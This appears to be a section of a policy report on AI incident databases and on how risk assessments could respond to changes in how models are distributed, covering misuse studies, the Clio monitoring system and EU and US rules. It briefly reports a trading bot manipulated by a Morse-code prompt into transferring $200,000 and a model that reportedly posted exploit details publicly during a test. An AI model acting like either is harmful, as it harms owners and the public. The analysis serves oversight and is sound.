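In *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google made an early attempt to classify misuse by tactic. They analysed about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024, and separated cases in which people exploited what a system can do, such as imitating someone's voice, from attacks on the system itself. Most cases were of the first kind and involved easily accessible features that required little technical skill.

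The finding that most recorded misuse needs little skill is some of the best evidence in incident records that distribution affects misuse. If it holds for misuse generally, each easier interface makes it possible for many more people to try. However, a clumsy deepfake of a politician is much more likely to reach the news than a skilled intrusion, so the records probably make misuse look cruder than it is. Better models can also reduce the skill a person needs, so the finding doesn't show how much misuse is due to easier access rather than more capable models.

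Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection called AIAAIC. For each incident, they recorded the type of output, who was harmed, what the harm was and what went wrong. Two researchers trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately and settled their disagreements.

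Li and colleagues found that most of the generative AI incidents they studied came from the way people used a system, and that most harmed someone other than the user. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that the vast majority harmed the user. Li and colleagues attribute this contrast to a difference between generative and older AI. The contrast could also come partly from the method, because the earlier study used a language model to classify incidents.

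When a report didn't say whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. They coded one incident, in which a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, as though the decision had been wrong. This is a reasonable rule for planning, but some of the harms in their results may not have happened.

The ranking of harms depends on who classifies the incidents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found unreliable outputs and bias to be the most common failures. In MIT's tracker, which covers the whole database, malicious actors are the most common category, and the vast majority of those incidents are fraud and targeted manipulation. The smaller study included only systems in production between 2019 and 2025 and used different categories.

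MIT also classes only 2% of incidents as arising before deployment. A database of harms from AI in use would have a similarly low share even if developers had foreseen every harm and released the systems anyway, so this figure does not show that assessments before release miss nearly everything.

According to MIT, the share of incidents in the tracker that involve fraud rose every year between 2021 and 2025, and tools for making images, voices and video now account for about half of all reports. Cheap apps could explain this pattern, but so could more convincing fakes.

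### Coding five incidents by distribution

The schemes in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* cover the sector, the system's goal, the technology, the technical failure and whether the harm was intentional. The OECD monitor has filters for industry, type of harm, task and level of autonomy. Autonomy comes closest to showing how a system was distributed, since it could distinguish an agent from a chat window, but it wouldn't distinguish an API from downloaded weights.

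A researcher could add two fields, one for how the person who caused the harm got access to the AI and one for whether that route was new. The table shows both fields for five incidents from Atherton's roundups, filled in from his titles and summaries.

| Incident | Likely code for the route | Where coders might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1365: AkiraBot used OpenAI's models to spam website chats and contact forms | API | The API was four years old, but automatic posting to thousands of small sites may count as a new route |
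| 1473: A Texas student posted a fake nude of a classmate on Snapchat | Unknown | Snapchat is how the picture spread, and the student could have made it with a nudify site, an app or a downloaded model |
| 1510: Meta's AI support bot enabled takeovers of Instagram accounts | Company chat service | If the bot could change account details itself, it was an agent |
| 1511: X users asked Grok to unredact photographs of women and children in the Epstein files | Public reply | One coder may see the December editing feature as the change, and another a failure of the January limits |
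| 1556: An X user got a Grok-linked trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens with a prompt in Morse code | Agent | The attacker needed only a public post, while the bot's owner had given it access to money |

In the last case, the attacker and the owner reached the AI by different routes, and the harm required both. The field should allow several answers, because coders who had to pick one route would leave out the most useful fact about the incident.

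The field would also often be empty, because victims and police usually see only the finished video. The AI Incident Database groups together incidents in which nobody has identified the generative tool, such as an investment scam that used a fake video of Guernsey's chief minister. Scams are the largest group in both of this year's batches that Atherton sorted, so the missing entries could easily change the overall result.

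Deciding whether a route was new would be harder still. Suppose two coders go through 100 incidents and ask whether each followed a change in distribution. Each says yes to 60, and they agree on 70. A common way to correct for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each said yes at random 60% of the time would agree on 52% of the incidents (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, which is not much higher than the MIT experts' agreement on severity, as measured by a related statistic. Both coders said yes to 45 incidents and at least one said yes to 75, so a supporter of the claim about distribution could report 75% while a sceptic reported 45%.

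Labeling incidents is also slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had labels from one of the main schemes for classifying harm. A language model could label incidents faster, but it can't identify the tool a scammer used if the news report doesn't mention it.

### More harm or more users

A rise in incidents can mean that AI has become more harmful or just that people use it more. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes separating the two by estimating exposure, meaning how much people use the system in question:

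harm = exposure × harm per unit of exposure

The framework suggests that limits on deployment or access might work best when exposure causes most of the growth, but people need to address the cause of the harm when the growth comes mostly from harm per use.

The 55% rise in the AI Incident Database's yearly total is hard to interpret without a figure for how much AI use grew. Over roughly the same period, from November 2024 to October 2025, ChatGPT's weekly users rose to about 2.3 times their earlier number. If AI use as a whole had grown at that rate, reported incidents per user would have fallen by about a third (1.55 ÷ 2.3 = 0.67). ChatGPT's growth is probably not a fair guide, though, because the database also covers robotaxis, facial recognition and deepfakes made with other tools.

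This division helps test the claim about distribution but doesn't settle it. Grok's public replies, for example, probably increased both the amount of use and the harm from each use. Coders would have to count both effects as distribution, and no record contains the figures they would need to do that.

### Harm and benefit that nobody reports

All three records depend mainly on published reports. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) therefore says the real number of incidents is probably higher. People who pay a blackmailer over a fake nude have good reason to keep quiet, and many victims of fraud never learn that AI was involved.

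Incident records can also easily miss harm that builds up slowly, because the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event. Li and colleagues give the gradual loss of critical thinking as an example. Emotional dependence on a chatbot also builds up slowly, and usually enters the record only after a death, a lawsuit or an interview.

Companies know about many events that outsiders don't. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI agents had been involved in tens of thousands of security incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) asked about the rest. The 11 entries on agents and cybersecurity in the summer batch gave no indication that the total was so high.

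Researchers could estimate part of the gap between recorded and actual incidents by comparing two databases, much as biologists estimate a fish population by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in the next. If one database has 50 incidents of some kind, another has 40, and 10 appear in both, the estimated total is 50 × 40 ÷ 10 = 200. The method assumes that being in one database doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But both databases rely on the news, so widely reported incidents tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither, and the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

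Media attention also changes over time. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though their number has risen. That could mean that AI is causing less harm relative to how much it is used, or that journalists are writing more about share prices and new models.

Incident records capture even less of the misuse that was prevented. When a model refuses to help a scammer and the scammer gives up, there is no event to report. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability, is in the database as Incident 1613 for reportedly posting details of an exploit on public websites during a test. The database does not include any attacks that the restriction prevented. Counting incidents would therefore make Anthropic's decision look worse than it was, and a developer that never ran such a test would have a cleaner record.

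There is no comparable count of benefits either. The OECD monitor's software has a "Beneficial Use" class, but it is for AI that counters an outside harm without adding a new one. Helping a student understand fractions wouldn't qualify, and no newspaper would report it. The *pragmatic classification framework* recommends at least subtracting the harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. For robotaxis, someone could estimate the prevented harm from the miles they drive and the crash rate of human drivers on the same roads. Nobody has an equivalent figure for most uses of a chatbot or an image generator.

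## Ways to reassess risk when distribution changes

Incident records usually don't show how a person got access to an AI system, so a developer can't rely on them to learn that an old assessment is out of date. Other proposals involve either watching what people do after a release to find new uses, or requiring someone to repeat the assessment when a product or its audience changes.

### Gradual rollout

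In a gradual rollout, a developer gives a model to a limited group, watches what happens and then widens access. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 and later made it a general policy, which it calls iterative deployment. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, which was a reason to treat early systems with far more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one.

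There is good evidence that developers learn about misuse from giving users access to a model. OpenAI discovered only through GPT-3's customers how common medical spam and racist role-play were. But a small trial can also mislead. For example, the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it.

The main objection to staged release is that some people get hurt before the developer learns of the harm. Suppose a new feature seriously harms one user in 100,000. If 10,000 people try it first, there is only about a 10% chance that it harms any of them (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the developer will probably see nothing wrong. If a million people try it, it will harm about ten. Keeping the first stage small limits how many people are hurt but makes rare harms harder to detect.

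OpenAI replies that holding everything back would leave society unprepared for stronger systems later. That is reasonable for harms that are small or reversible. For other harms, OpenAI says it may limit a model to trusted users, or release tools the AI has developed while keeping the AI itself private. It also says that before sharing a model's weights, a developer should consider how malicious people could modify the model. If a rollout ends with open weights, nobody can undo that last stage.

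In a staged release, developers also see only how the people in each stage use the model. They can learn little about what strangers will do with the same model in public replies by watching 10,000 paying subscribers for a month, so each trial should resemble the next channel as closely as possible.

### Clio and the analysis of real use

Once a model has millions of users, staff can't read enough conversations to notice new uses, and most users wouldn't want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to deal with both problems.

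Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model summarises what each user wanted and leaves out private details. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then uses the embeddings to group the summaries into clusters. A model gives each cluster a title and description, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse without deciding in advance what to look for.

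In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, which they banned. A test before release would have been unlikely to catch this, because writing keywords is harmless and only the pattern across accounts revealed the spam. Clio also found several accounts that were reselling access to Claude, a distribution channel that Anthropic had not approved.

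Anthropic used Clio again in October 2024, when the company first let Claude operate a computer. It had already red teamed the feature but knew it couldn't anticipate everything. Staff used Clio's results to improve safeguards and act against some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues don't name a use that the red team had missed, so this case is weaker evidence than the spam network.

Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic looks for misuse. In ordinary research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose summary contains private information. Anthropic switches off both steps for safety work, because a new kind of misuse may involve few accounts and staff need to identify the account holders. Only a few authorised people can see the results.

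Even the full protections may not be enough. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in Clio's final clusters, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a way to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some personal information might get through, and say Anthropic audits the protections regularly. Clio is less intrusive than having staff read conversations at random, but it still reduces users' privacy.

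Clio also misses many uses. A use that appears in one conversation in a million would turn up about 50 times in 50 million conversations. Processing that many would cost roughly $24,000 at the same rate, which Anthropic could afford, but the algorithm might scatter the 50 relevant conversations among other clusters. Clio covers only part of the API traffic and excludes some organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. No developer can monitor a model that people have downloaded, so this method would have missed nearly everything people did with Stable Diffusion.

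### Threat reports and sharing between companies

OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of the misuse they find, which lets other developers look for the same methods. Private sharing could be faster. A company that bans a group could pass on the group's technical traces, and other companies could search their own records for them. Sharing matters most when attackers divide their work among several companies' models, since each company may see only harmless pieces.

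Antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may discourage such sharing. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in Congress. According to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), it would let companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes statements of support from Google and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations exchange security warnings.

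The bill is mainly about national security and foreign rivals who copy a model by training on its answers, so it would suit a case like the 2025 espionage campaign better than sexual deepfakes or emotional dependence. There is also little evidence yet of how much misuse would be caught through sharing, because published reports contain only the cases companies chose to reveal.

Criminals can also learn methods from a detailed report. Companies can reduce that risk by sharing the sensitive details privately and publishing a general account, but outsiders then have less to check. Critics of Anthropic's espionage report made this complaint.

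### Duties to report incidents

A legal or contractual duty gives companies less choice about what to reveal, at least to regulators. The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and sets deadlines for an initial report once a developer knows its model was involved in a serious incident.

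| Result of the incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer must describe the chain of events that led to the harm and later analyse its causes, which could reveal how people got access to the model. But a report arrives after the harm. If the Grok images belonged in the last row and xAI knew about them by 31 December, its reporting deadline would have been 15 January, around the day X imposed its second limit. The report would have come too late to help the first victims, though it could have warned regulators about other companies planning a similar feature.

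California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center (California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The law's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape control. It excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. This exclusion removes trivial cases, but also the risk from a model that makes obscure public information easy for millions of people to use.

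### What the EU's code requires when use changes

The *Code of Practice* is the clearest existing attempt to make developers repeat an assessment. Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the safety chapter must assess the model's "systemic risks" and send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they are acceptable. The report must state how the developer assumes people will use the model and build it into other systems, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the developer's argument.

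The developer must update the report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined that argument. The listed examples include a material change in the model's use or in its integration into AI systems, access to additional tools, and serious incidents or near misses. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as models whose capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed.

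The deadline for a new assessment depends on the kind of change. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. The code treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version, so giving a chatbot access to email would probably count as a change. In other cases, the developer has a "reasonable time" after it learns of the problem. A price cut or a new button for an unchanged model might well be one of these cases, and people could then use it for weeks before the developer finished the assessment.

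The code addresses distribution by listing release strategies and the number of users among the sources of risk, and by suggesting user access as a trigger for quick extra tests. But it counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and developers must normally define their risk levels in terms of capability.

This makes it unclear how the code would apply to Grok's editing button. The code lists intimate images made without consent as an example for developers to consider, and the button was plainly a new integration. But xAI could argue that much weaker models already made such images, so the risk wasn't specific to advanced ones. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter have asked the European Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks at the frontier of capability. That would keep the work manageable, but it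 would exclude many of the harms that come mainly from distribution.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the duty works. Developers send full reports to the AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

### Designation by number of users

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to services based on how many people use them, regardless of what their technology can do. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reported that ChatGPT had averaged 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March, about 3.5 times the threshold of 45 million.

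OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's risks every year, covering illegal content, the protection of minors, physical and mental wellbeing, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Like X, it must also assess new functions likely to have a critical impact before it launches them. Sources disagree about when these duties begin. Stanciuc gives both the end of November and four months from the designation, which would be the end of December. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) also gives the end of December, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027.

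Reassessing risk based on user counts captures growth that capability tests don't measure, and covers problems such as emotional dependence that a list of catastrophic risks leaves out. The process was slow in this case, though. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million EU users of ChatGPT's search feature by October 2025. Regulators then had to decide whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is legally a search engine, and they made the designation ten months later.

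The threshold also misses small services and dangerous models with few users. The 181 nudify sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study had a combined total of about 40 million monthly visitors worldwide, so none could have reached 45 million in the EU. Claude Mythos Preview, which went to about 50 organisations, would have been far below the threshold.

Some evidence suggests that yearly assessments pick up new uses. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Google added risks from people using AI to think about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots. But the assessment was mostly recording problems that were already public knowledge. X acknowledged this year that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere, so a duty to assess a risk doesn't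 guarantee that a company will examine its own part in it.

### What the US proposals react to

Three major bills on advanced AI are before the US Congress or in draft. The table draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The details of the FRONTIER Act come from its July version, which its sponsor has since revised, as described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Representative Trahan, 2026) and *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Obernolte).

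| Bill | What it covers | When an assessment or report is due |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release, which needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developers that spend heavily on AI research | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model, plus a yearly audit |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Frontier models | Before deployment inside or outside the company |

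All three respond to a model's release and to its capability, or to spending as a rough sign of capability. None appears to require a new assessment when a model gains 100 million users. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether one was required would depend largely on how a new government office defined "substantial modification". If the office counted only changes to the weights, a developer could add a free public button that runs an old model without producing a new report.

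The SAFE AI Act responds to an objection in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Before a model's release, thieves can steal it and the company's own staff can misuse it, so checks tied to public release come too late to prevent either. METR wants earlier testing and better security, but agrees that tests before release can prevent outsiders from misusing an API.

Some narrower US bills do set rules based on who uses AI. The SAFE KIDS Act, for example, would require chatbots to protect children from harmful content and emotional dependence, according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*. Congress could add similar triggers to the larger bills but hasn't yet.

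### Listing the channels in advance

Without waiting for a law or an incident, a developer can list every channel it plans to use or that others are likely to build, and review its threat model for each before release. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball offers a starting list of four "distribution modes": open weights, fully open source, hosting through an API or user interface, and running on the user's own device. The list needs more detail, because a private chat window, a public reply button and an agent with access to email could all count as hosted.

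The *Code of Practice* already covers part of this. It requires developers to test a model with tools and software like those they plan to use with it or are considering, and to take account of how people use similar models.

The evidence for this method is retrospective. People can foresee some channels. Solaiman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that somebody would build an API for producing text in bulk, and X knew about its own editing button. It would have been much harder to predict in August 2022 that strangers would combine Stable Diffusion, add-on files and cryptocurrency payments into a nudify industry. A list of channels can also become a formality, with the same paragraph copied under each heading. To avoid that, the developer could write down an estimate for each channel and later compare it with what happened.

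### An example with a cloned voice

Suppose a company has a model that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording. It plans to sell an app first, open an API six months later and publish the weights after a year. One of its threat models is a fraudster who phones parents in their child's voice and asks for money. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | App | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
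| Fraudsters with access | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Calls each makes in a month | 20 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of calls that succeed | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Victims a month | 20 | 500 | 5,000 |

The app copies a voice only after the person it belongs to reads a random sentence aloud, which stops most people from copying someone else's. A few fraudsters get around this, but they have to make each call by hand. The company can see when one account copies 40 voices in a week and close that account.

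The API attracts fewer fraudsters because customers have to identify themselves, but those who do get access can connect the model to dialling software and a chatbot that holds the conversation. Each call is less convincing than one made by a patient human, but each fraudster makes 250 times as many. A test of how well the model copies voices would give the same score as before. Six months of data from the app would also have revealed little about automated calls, since nobody could make them through the app.

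After this calculation, the company could keep the consent check on its own servers and limit each new account to 200 calls a month. That would cut the number of victims from 500 to 20, at least until the fraudsters opened more accounts. Like WhatsApp's forwarding limits, the cap restricts how widely people can use the tool without changing what it does.

If the company released the weights, users could delete both safeguards from their own copies, and the company would no longer see the calls. But someone losing their voice to an illness could keep a copy of that voice on their own device and use it even if the company raised its prices or shut down. The company might decide to give the weights only to makers of speech aids. It would have to make that choice before the first public download, whereas it could correct a mistake with the API later.

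The rules described above would do little to force the company to do this analysis. A specialised voice model would probably fall outside the EU's code and the three main US bills, and the company would need a huge audience to meet the Digital Services Act's threshold. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would ban digital impersonation with intent to defraud, and the AI Scam Prevention Act, which would contain a similar ban and make callers disclose the use of AI that imitates a human. Both bills mainly target the caller, who in this example is already a criminal.

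### How many triggers can assessors handle?

Requiring a full assessment after every change would soon overwhelm the people who have to read the results. Suppose that five leading developers each make 50 changes a year to prices, features and integrations, and that a regulator needs 40 working days of staff time to review each one. The reviews would take 10,000 working days a year, which is full-time work for about 45 people. The people who drafted the EU code's safety chapter have recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's entire AI safety unit, and complained that nobody there currently has the job of following developments at the frontier.

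American regulators could have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that requiring government testing before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could keep up with new models. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill's new office would also have to license private assessors, review every incident report and revise the rules on which developers the law covers.

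A developer could answer a page of questions about each change in distribution, and do a full assessment only if the answers showed a large difference in who could use the model or whom they could affect. Every tenfold increase in users could also trigger a full assessment. ChatGPT would have met this trigger only three times since its first week, at 10 million, 100 million and one billion users, which is few enough for a regulator to study each one properly. But this trigger would have missed Grok's editing button, which X gave to people who were already using the site, so regulators would also need a trigger for features that let users do something new to strangers.
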